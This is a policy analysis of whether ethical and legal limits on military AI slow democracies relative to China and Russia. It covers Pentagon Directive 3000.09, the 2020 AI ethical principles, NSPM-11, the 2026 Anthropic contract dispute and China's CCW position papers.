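# Do ethical and legal limits on military AI handicap democracies against autocracies?

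## The argument and the American rules it is aimed at

Military artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from software that sorts intelligence reports to drones that find and strike targets on their own. Every state that uses it must obey the law of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. The United States has added limits of its own, including ethical principles, testing requirements, legal reviews and reports to Congress. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy that dates from 2012.

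Some officials and analysts think that ethical and legal limits on military AI leave democracies militarily worse off than autocracies that lack them, especially China and Russia. This is the handicap argument, and it has three premises.

1. Ethical and legal limits delay useful AI systems in democracies, or forbid them.
2. Rival autocracies carry no comparable limits.
3. The limits cost more in speed than they gain in reliability, lawful conduct and trust.

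The conclusion that the limits leave democracies weaker depends on all three premises. A rule that delays a weapon by six months does no relative harm if the rival's own procedures take as long, and it may do some good if the delay exposes a fault that would have killed friendly troops.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande made a recent version of the argument in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They wrote that Russia has come closest to a fully autonomous drone, "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has", and that deliberation cannot make the United States learn as fast as Russia. Yet their paper names no American system that an ethical or legal rule delayed. They attribute the American lag mostly to organization: programs built from the top down around grand concepts, separate software in each service, and effort spent on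 making old equipment communicate.

People who make the argument often treat slower adoption, fewer permitted uses and worse results in battle as the same thing. Suppose two armies buy the same drone. If one spends an extra year on tests, it adopts the drone more slowly. If it fields the drone on the same day as its rival but makes operators confirm every target, it loses no time but permits fewer uses. Neither difference determines which army does better in combat. The drone that arrived late may work more often. Confirming a target may take only a few seconds, or it may make the drone useless once the enemy jams the radio link. Procurement records can show delay and the text of the rules can show what they forbid, but only fighting or realistic trials can provide evidence about combat results.

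### Robert Work's early version

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, made an early form of the argument at a Washington Post event in March 2016. According to the newspaper's report, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *The killer robot threat*, Work said that the United States would not "delegate lethal authority to a machine" but that other countries might. He said the American military relied heavily on the judgment of its troops, whereas authoritarian regimes might like weapons that act independently because such weapons concentrate the power to act among a handful of leaders.

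Work had offered a related reason three months earlier. Defense One (2015) quoted Work as saying that regimes that regard people as weaknesses and do not trust them will "naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions", with the Soviet Union as the precedent. Work called this a hypothesis. It supports the second premise only in part, because it predicts what autocrats will want but does not show that no law or policy restrains them. These remarks do not include the third premise either. Work expected rivals to choose differently but did not say that the American choice would lose a war.

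Work also made exceptions, letting machines act alone when events move too fast for humans to react. Breaking Defense (2016) reported three such areas: missile defense, electronic warfare and cyber operations.

The pledge never to delegate lethal authority was stricter than the written policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The policy sets conditions on them, and had done so for more than three years when Work spoke. Any assessment of how much the rules handicap the United States has to start with those conditions.

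### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The current text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days in a 2026 White House memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The directive's categories depend on what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

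An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a person has selected, though it may track and rank those targets, time the shot and home in on them. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on.

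The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, had "human operator" where the 2023 text has "operator". Removing "human" changed the meaning less than it seems to, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The phrase covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of target such as a model of tank. A weapon ordered to destroy any tanks it meets is therefore autonomous, even though a person wrote the order. But formations move, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of the problem this causes. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have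 scattered to seek cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is meant to be used as well as how it is built. Anduril, an American defense company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognize and track targets and coordinate with others in a swarm. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. Used that way, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it has most of the technology of an autonomous one.

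Much military AI falls outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Bondar and Mande object to how people apply that last exclusion in practice. They want the definition to cover software that assigns targets to a whole force, because people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions. Their remedy for a lagging military would therefore bring more systems under the directive.

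### Human judgment and testing

The directive's central standard for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department left "appropriate" open on purpose. A 2018 government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, described it as "a flexible term" because the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon.

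The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment in this sense means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who understands a weapon, chooses where and when to use it, and launches it lawfully may satisfy the standard without seeing the target. Pentagon officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports one official's claim that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't require this. Critics who blame the directive for banning machine decisions and officials who praise it for doing so both misread it.

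The testing rules are more concrete. Developers must check the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, looking for unexpected behavior. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. When engineers change the software after initial operational testing, they must test again to make sure the changes have not degraded critical safety features.

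The rules do not require perfection. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The definition explicitly excludes minimizing failures by never firing the weapon.

### The senior review

Autonomous weapons that aren't exempt need approval from three top officials at each of two stages. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign at both stages. The third official differs between the stages, as the table shows.

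| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third approver | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training make it possible |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
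| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to meet them | Deployment and use will meet them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, a decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing process. For other programs, it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding is defined as putting a weapon into operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A laboratory or company can therefore build and fly an early prototype without any of these signatures.

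Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so long as they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting equipment
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

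These exemptions and the exclusion of cyber capabilities largely overlap with Work's exceptions. The senior review does not impede defense against incoming missiles, where human reactions are most clearly too slow.

For all other systems, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the senior review. The directive's separate sections on testing and legal review still apply, as does the law of war, which no Pentagon official can waive.

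The 2023 revision tightened this system in some places and loosened it in others. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version and is now at the Center for a New American Security, reviewed the text paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023). The revision added the geographic limit on engagements to the existing time limit. It clarified that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs review even if it also has a semi-autonomous one, and that substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environments or targets require a new review. The department also loosened the rules by dropping the requirement that people be physically near a supervised defensive weapon and by letting commanders put such weapons on uncrewed vessels without special approval. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a system works as intended,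 whereas the old text said it must "ensure" this.

Scharre also noticed that the old purchasing process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. Program offices must now document the answer, and a working group of officials from across the department advises them when they are unsure.

### The ethical principles

In February 2020, the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for all of the department's AI, not only weapons. "Responsible" means that personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for what the AI does. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the people who work with the AI must understand how it operates and be able to audit its methods and data. "Reliable" means that the AI has well-defined uses and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness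 within those uses throughout its service life. "Governable" means that the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can switch it off when it acts in unintended ways.

On their own, these principles are broad commitments with no procedure attached, and Scharre writes that before 2023 it was unclear how they related to the weapons directive. The current directive requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them, and officials must check this at both stages of the senior review. It also requires the department's research and AI chiefs to turn the principles into requirements that engineers can test. Several of the principles overlap with what a military would want regardless of ethics, such as a weapon that works within known limits and that somebody can shut off.

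### What Congress hears

The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it. Congress has responded with three notification requirements in its annual defense policy laws, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes. Under the law for fiscal year 2024, the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2025 law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 law, whose text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, gives the secretary 30 days after issuing a waiver to send the committees the waiver's rationale, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice must be unclassified but may carry a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

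None of these provisions makes the Pentagon wait for permission. The committees learn of a waiver after the deputy secretary has granted it, so the laws add paperwork and political exposure but little or no delay. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger draft that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also spell out what human judgment requires, including a way to intervene or terminate and a record of how the weapon selected its targets.

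### One weapon through the procedure

Suppose the Army wants a new loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it has a target and then crashes into it. This one hunts mobile air-defense radars. The operator draws a box on a map, sets a one-hour time limit and launches the drone. The drone chooses which radar to attack inside the box, and the operator can recall it at any point before it dives. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, already detects and attacks radar emitters in a similar way.

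The drone is an armed, guided weapon, so the directive applies. The drone is autonomous because the operator has chosen an area and a type of target rather than a specific target group. If the recall button works in time to prevent unacceptable damage, the drone counts as operator-supervised, which is still a form of autonomous weapon.

Supervision doesn't exempt this drone either, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover defense and this drone is used to attack. The Army could skip the senior review if it used the same airframe to circle a base and ram incoming drones under an operator's supervision. Using it to attack requires the review unless the design stays close enough to one that the officials have already approved.

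Before formal development, the Army sends its request to the under secretary for policy. The three approvers check that the design keeps the drone within its set area and time limit, and that the drone ends the attack or contacts the operator if it cannot stay within them. They also look at how the targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets, such as a civilian airfield radar or a family sheltering near a military radar. Lawyers complete a preliminary review. Before fielding, the Army has to demonstrate how the drone performs when an enemy jams the recall link or sets out decoy emitters, and show that trained soldiers understand what it will do on its own.

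The Army could shorten the approval process by removing the autonomous mode and having the operator select each radar. The drone would then be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review, though not from testing or legal review. A commander in the field could not then switch to autonomous attacks without the senior review. In a war, the Army could also seek a waiver through one of the officials entitled to request it. If it later wanted the approved drone to attack trucks instead of radars, the drone would probably have to go through both stages again because its targets had changed.

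The directive's review section sets no deadline for the approvers. They could sign in a few weeks or let the request sit for a year without breaking the rules.

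## Whether these rules have slowed American adoption

No weapon went through the senior review in the directive's first six years, although a review without a deadline could hold one up for years. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in March 2019 that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to the article, either no proposed weapon had the mix of autonomy and lethality that triggers the review, or officials had waived the review for any that did. In both cases, no program spent time waiting for the three approvers.

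That doesn't settle the first premise, because a rule can slow a military down without anyone applying it. Program managers who expect a refusal may drop an idea early, leaving no record of a delay. The lack of reviews could therefore mean either that the rule never mattered, because nobody had a weapon ready for it, or that it discouraged people from proposing such weapons.

There is some evidence that the rule never mattered. Human Rights Watch quotes a Congressional Research Service briefing that attributed the lack of reviews to the fact that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. Even in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense, the most advanced programs were still experiments. They included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship. The review starts only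 at formal development, which these programs had not reached. But the rule may still have deterred development, because people who thought the Pentagon would refuse an autonomous weapon would also have kept it out of formal development.

### A ban that did not exist

The best evidence that the directive discouraged adoption comes from Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote it in 2023. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that before the rewrite, many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to believe the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

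Horowitz describes three myths about the directive: that it bans some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human "in the loop" for each use of force, and that it restricts research and prototypes. Though false, these beliefs create "imaginary — and then real — barriers", because people who fear the bureaucracy hold back from projects that the technology would support. Senior leaders have added to the confusion. One Air Force official spoke of the service's commitment to "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners use and that the US government has consistently opposed.

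Horowitz illustrates how much the policy allows with a hypothetical air-to-air missile for a war in which radio links fail. A commander authorizes the attack and a pilot launches the missile, which nobody can then call back. It switches on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to find an enemy aircraft, and destroys it. Horowitz thinks this satisfies the standard of human judgment, because accountable people decided to use force and to use that weapon. A program manager who mistakenly believed that the policy requires a human in the loop would not have proposed such a missile.

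People who knew the weapons were legal still faced a procedural problem. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review but didn't specify how to start one or whom to ask.

Horowitz names no project that anyone abandoned for these reasons, and blames the directive's readers rather than its text, which Horowitz's own office wrote. But Horowitz also admits that the 2023 rewrite did not clear up the myths, and the official who claimed in 2026 that the directive had always kept a human in the loop was repeating one of them. Some deterrence therefore seems likely, but nobody has shown how much.

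If myths about the policy are slowing adoption, the Pentagon can correct them without lifting any limit. Horowitz wants the department to tell its own people plainly that the policy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and to stop describing human control in terms of "loops". Those who think the limits handicap democracies can fairly reply that if a military misreads its own rule for more than a decade, the confusion is one of the drawbacks of having the rule.

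### Why campaigners think the directive helps the Pentagon

Horowitz said in January 2023 that the rewrite was meant to establish "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of the directive, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). The rewrite was also due, because the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

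The new version is 24 pages, up from 15, and has a flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a group that favors stricter limits on weapons, thought the extra pages would speed things up. He told Breaking Defense that the text was meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now see which criteria they had to satisfy.

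Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" because it makes it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons so long as developers follow existing laws and principles. Human Rights Watch made a similar case at greater length. It pointed out that the directive bans no weapon, not even one that targets people, and that officials can waive the senior review. The directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It also allows sales abroad, after which the United States no longer has sole control of the weapons.

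Human Rights Watch noticed that the definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of failure the testing rules exist to prevent, changed between 2012 and 2023. The 2012 definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 definition covers force "against" such people or objects. On a strict reading, the new definition would not cover a weapon that hits the intended tank but also damages a nearby clinic. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had meant to broaden the definition, not narrow it.

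The exemptions also leave the military room to field autonomous weapons without senior approval. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. The 2023 text exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, so the Army could give the dog an autonomous cannon without that approval. If the dog wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them. Kallenborn pointed out that this depends heavily on how "defending" is interpreted. Tanks also usually have people inside, although the exemption covers only defense against equipment.

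Human Rights Watch and Horowitz agree that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, despite their different incentives. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons, so it has reason to stress how little the directive forbids, while Horowitz has reason to present it as a serious safeguard.

### What the Pentagon has stopped saying

The 2019 statement may be out of date. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to comment on particular systems when asked whether any weapon had since gone through the review. One senior official said at a conference in August 2023 that "we have started that process" and suggested that the details were classified. Reviews may well have taken place since 2019, but outsiders can't tell how long they took.

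There is better evidence that restraint limits what American weapons are allowed to do once fielded. According to Just Security, only doctrine and policy keep some weapons capable of full autonomy in semi-autonomous use, and there were no reports by July 2026 that the United States had authorized an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The senior review gives developers a reason to leave out an autonomous mode, since a drone without one avoids the review. But Just Security also writes that policies restricting autonomy often come from technical limits, including unexpected interactions with the environment and the risk of hacking. A commander who doesn't trust the software would keep an operator in charge regardless of the directive.

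Technical limits hold back some autonomous weapons much more than others. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that software can identify enemy ships or planes than that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. An autonomous tank may be one of the hardest weapons to build and test because it would meet such varied situations and targets. If the United States fields an autonomous anti-ship missile long before an autonomous tank, ethics rules will probably not be the main reason.

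### Other causes of delay

In their July 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar and Mande blame slow adoption mostly on how the Pentagon organizes its software. Their main example is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The Pentagon starts with a grand concept and then spends years getting it to the troops. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary in effect made the Maven Smart System, targeting software that troops already use, the backbone of the plan.

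The services kept building their own versions anyway. The Navy has Project Overmatch and the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System. The Army has a Maven contract but is also paying two teams of companies to build prototypes of a different system. In May 2026 it brought contractors to Fort Carson in Colorado for a sprint to get their systems to exchange data. Drone makers add to the problem by selling control software that works only with their own drones. Army units also told CSIS that they were still struggling with mismatched versions of a basic tactical app.

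If the Pentagon withdrew Directive 3000.09, all of these problems would remain. Bondar and Mande come closest to the handicap argument when they warn against "indefinite caution". But their remedy is to experiment with autonomy in American training and exercises, which the directive already allows without a senior review.

They also say that the problem is not a lack of money, talent or industrial capacity. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagrees about money and capacity in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The problems it lists are shallow munitions stocks, industrial constraints, the "lagging pace of acquisitions" and the slow use of lessons from modern battlefields. It adds that the military ran on stopgap funding for all of fiscal year 2025, for the first time. Appropriators have an obvious interest in finding that the military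 needs more money. But ethical rules appear neither in their list nor in Bondar and Mande's account of how the Pentagon builds software.

The Pentagon has evidently been slow to approve counter-drone weapons, even though most of them should be exempt from the senior review because they jam drones, shoot at targets that a person has picked, or defend a site under supervision. In a November 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to reform the department's "historically lengthy approval processes" for buying and fielding these weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. This is rough evidence that the senior review is not the main obstacle.

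Hegseth's largest reform, the new Autonomous Warfare Command, also concerns purchasing and organization. It is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). It will bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The target for it to begin operating is October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

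To show that an ethical limit caused a delay, someone would have to name a program, give the dates on which it sought and received approval, and show that nothing else held it up in between. Neither Horowitz nor Bondar and Mande do this for the senior review, and none of them traces a delay to the 2020 ethical principles. The yearly reports on approvals that Congress now requires might help if the Pentagon included the dates and the committees released the reports.

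### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Trump administration acted as though these rules had slowed adoption. On January 9, Hegseth told the department to adopt a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order directly targeted the conditions that companies put in their contracts, rather than rules written by officials. The Arms Control Association took it to imply that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

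Anthropic, an American AI company, set such conditions on Claude, the first commercial language model authorized for use on classified networks. In February, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, the company raised concerns about reports that the military had used Claude in planning attacks on Venezuela and Iran. It also rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", canceled its federal contracts and began moving to other companies' models. Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits, which were still pending in June.

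The dispute is good evidence that private ethical limits can hinder a democratic government. A company in the United States can refuse a contract term and then sue the government. But the limits covered only two uses and left the military many others. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Even after the break, the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

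It is unclear how much time the military lost or who was responsible. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, and the government chose to cancel all of its contracts with the company, including work the limits did not affect. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the larger problem was dependence on single suppliers. A military with several approved models can drop one without losing much time.

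### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

President Trump signed the memorandum known as NSPM-11 on June 5. Its introduction states the first two premises of the handicap argument, claiming that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors used military AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House text gives no example of a system that the bureaucracy delayed.

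The orders that follow are milder than the introduction. They speed up the purchase of models from several vendors, but they also require AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means that people can monitor and correct a system, which is close to "governable" in the 2020 principles. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing. The administration blamed bureaucracy for slow adoption, but it kept requirements much like the ones it inherited. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, did not see a dramatic break either.

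The memorandum was stricter with companies. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, and exceptions can last no more than a year. Companies must not be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Shanahan had no doubt that this came from the Anthropic dispute.

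For autonomous weapons, the important order was to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also cause such an incident deliberately by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. These warnings count against the third premise because they imply that safeguards add to military strength. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks, and he asked for answers by June 26.

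Shanahan thought the three-month deadline was tight but realistic for modest changes. He thought a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time, and he called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

The deadline was September 3. By early December 2026, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon had finished a new one. The new version might drop the senior review or only make minor changes to the definitions.

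### The defense bill

Congress might act first by writing the review into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the yearly defense policy bill proposes this. The draft is largely friendly to autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its own policy and leaves it more freedom over the details.

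Parts of the Senate draft could slow adoption more than the directive has. Weapons would have to allow for human supervision and have a fail-safe that restores manual control, as well as a means to intervene or terminate. Horowitz's hypothetical missile, which nobody can call back after launch, might not meet these requirements. The draft also requires the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If weapons were then delayed waiting for tests, the shortage of testers would be as much a cause as the rule.

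None of this had become law by early December, when Congress was still debating what to put in the defense bill. On July 14 the Senate voted 50–46 to take up its version, short of the 60 votes it needed, and eight days later the House passed its own bill by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The delay had little to do with AI. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Democrats in both chambers opposed the bill because of the war in Iran. The House had also tied it to a disputed law on voter identification.

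## What China and Russia have committed themselves to

China has supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, in one form or another, since 2016. Russia opposes a binding treaty, as does the United States. These positions cast some doubt on the second premise of the handicap argument, that rival autocracies have no comparable limits. But a diplomatic position does not by itself restrain a government, which can call for a ban in Geneva while its army builds the weapon.

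Most of the relevant texts come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

### China's texts from 2016 to 2025

In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China initially backed a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons "to fill the legal gap", modeled on the one that bans blinding lasers. It doubted that these weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and thought they could not weigh civilian harm against military gain. It also predicted that they would make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent.

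In its 2016 paper, China rejected national legal reviews of new weapons as a solution to these concerns, because they vary from state to state and have no binding force. It also called "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" too vague to define the human role. Human judgment is the central standard of Directive 3000.09, so China was asking for a stricter definition than the American one.

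By April 2018 China's position had changed, a shift that Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, traced in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). China's new paper left out the binding protocol, but a few days later its delegation announced that it wanted a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could still develop and stockpile the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

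In December 2021 China submitted a broader paper covering the development, deployment and use of military AI. In it, China called for an "effective governance regime" to prevent disasters and said it hoped to avoid an arms race, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The Chinese envoy also said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

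China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) again called for a binding ban and did not limit the ban to use. It divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which each country should regulate in its own way.

Since then, China has attached a condition. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (October 2025) supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". States would first have to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what the rules should cover. In a forum that works by consensus, the United States and Russia could block that agreement indefinitely. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting a month later, mentions neither a ban nor a binding treaty.

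### The five features and the radar-hunting drone

In its 2018 paper, China said that lethal autonomous weapons have five features. The 2022 paper used nearly the same list to define "unacceptable" weapons and proposed banning those with all five. The table applies the list to the earlier example of a radar-hunting loitering munition, which the operator can recall until it dives.

| Feature | What it means | Does the drone have it? |
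|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, because the operator can intervene until the dive |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, because the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it attacks only radars in a set area |
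| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No, unless its makers let it learn in the field |

The drone has one of the five features. If the Army removed the recall link, it might have three, but it would still attack only radars and would not learn on its own, so China's proposed ban would not cover it. The American directive would require the senior review for either version.

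This ban seems to cover few weapons, if any, that anybody would want. A machine that kills regardless of its target already violates the law of war, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum argues that requiring all five features at once leaves out many weapons that China is developing. Some of those could still break the law of war, for example by failing to recognize civilians in a crowded area.

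The Chinese military itself uses a much wider definition. Kania quotes its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The radar-hunting drone fits that definition easily.

On one point, though, the 2022 paper is stricter than American policy. It counts a weapon as acceptable only if humans can suspend it "at any time". Horowitz's hypothetical air-to-air missile, which nobody can call back after launch, would fail that test, although Horowitz thinks the directive allows it. The missile would not count as unacceptable either, because it attacks only aircraft. Some of the weapons that militaries most want for fighting under jamming fall into neither of China's two categories.

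### The 2021 paper beside the American rules

China's 2021 paper is closer in scope to the Pentagon's AI ethical principles than to the directive. The 2022 paper built on it and added detail about weapons, so the table combines the two.

| | American rules | China's 2021 and 2022 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All Defense Department AI under the principles; most armed systems with autonomy under the directive | All military AI in 2021; lethal autonomous weapons in 2022 |
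| Human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Acceptable weapons stay under human control, and humans can suspend them at any time |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an adaptive adversary, repeated after software changes | Weapons should be secure and reliable, with no set procedure |
| Responsible officials | Three named posts approve at each of two stages | None named |
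| Legal review | A preliminary review, then a full one | Weapons must comply with the law of war, with no set procedure for checking |
| Enforcement | Officials can refuse approval, and Congress receives notices and reports | Each country decides on its own measures |

American rules are far more specific than the Chinese papers on everything except human control. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China because the directive is binding on the US defense department, while the Chinese papers are proposals to other governments. A fairer comparison would be with an internal regulation of the People's Liberation Army. If a detailed one exists, the diplomatic papers would not necessarily mention it.

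### Ambiguity or concern

Kania thinks China may be keeping its legal position vague on purpose, so that it can develop autonomous weapons while appearing to side with states that want a ban. The Chinese military has a doctrine it calls legal warfare, which treats international law partly as a means of restricting opponents while avoiding restrictions on itself. A campaign against killer robots would put more pressure on the United States, where public opinion can affect policy, than on China. Mako reaches a similar conclusion and calls China's position comfortable and low-risk.

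Some evidence also supports taking China at its word. Kania cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China after Mao sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it. In its 2017 plan for AI development, China called for more international cooperation on AI law. In 2018, its delegation said human involvement mattered because weapons could break away from human control, which any government would fear in its own arsenal.

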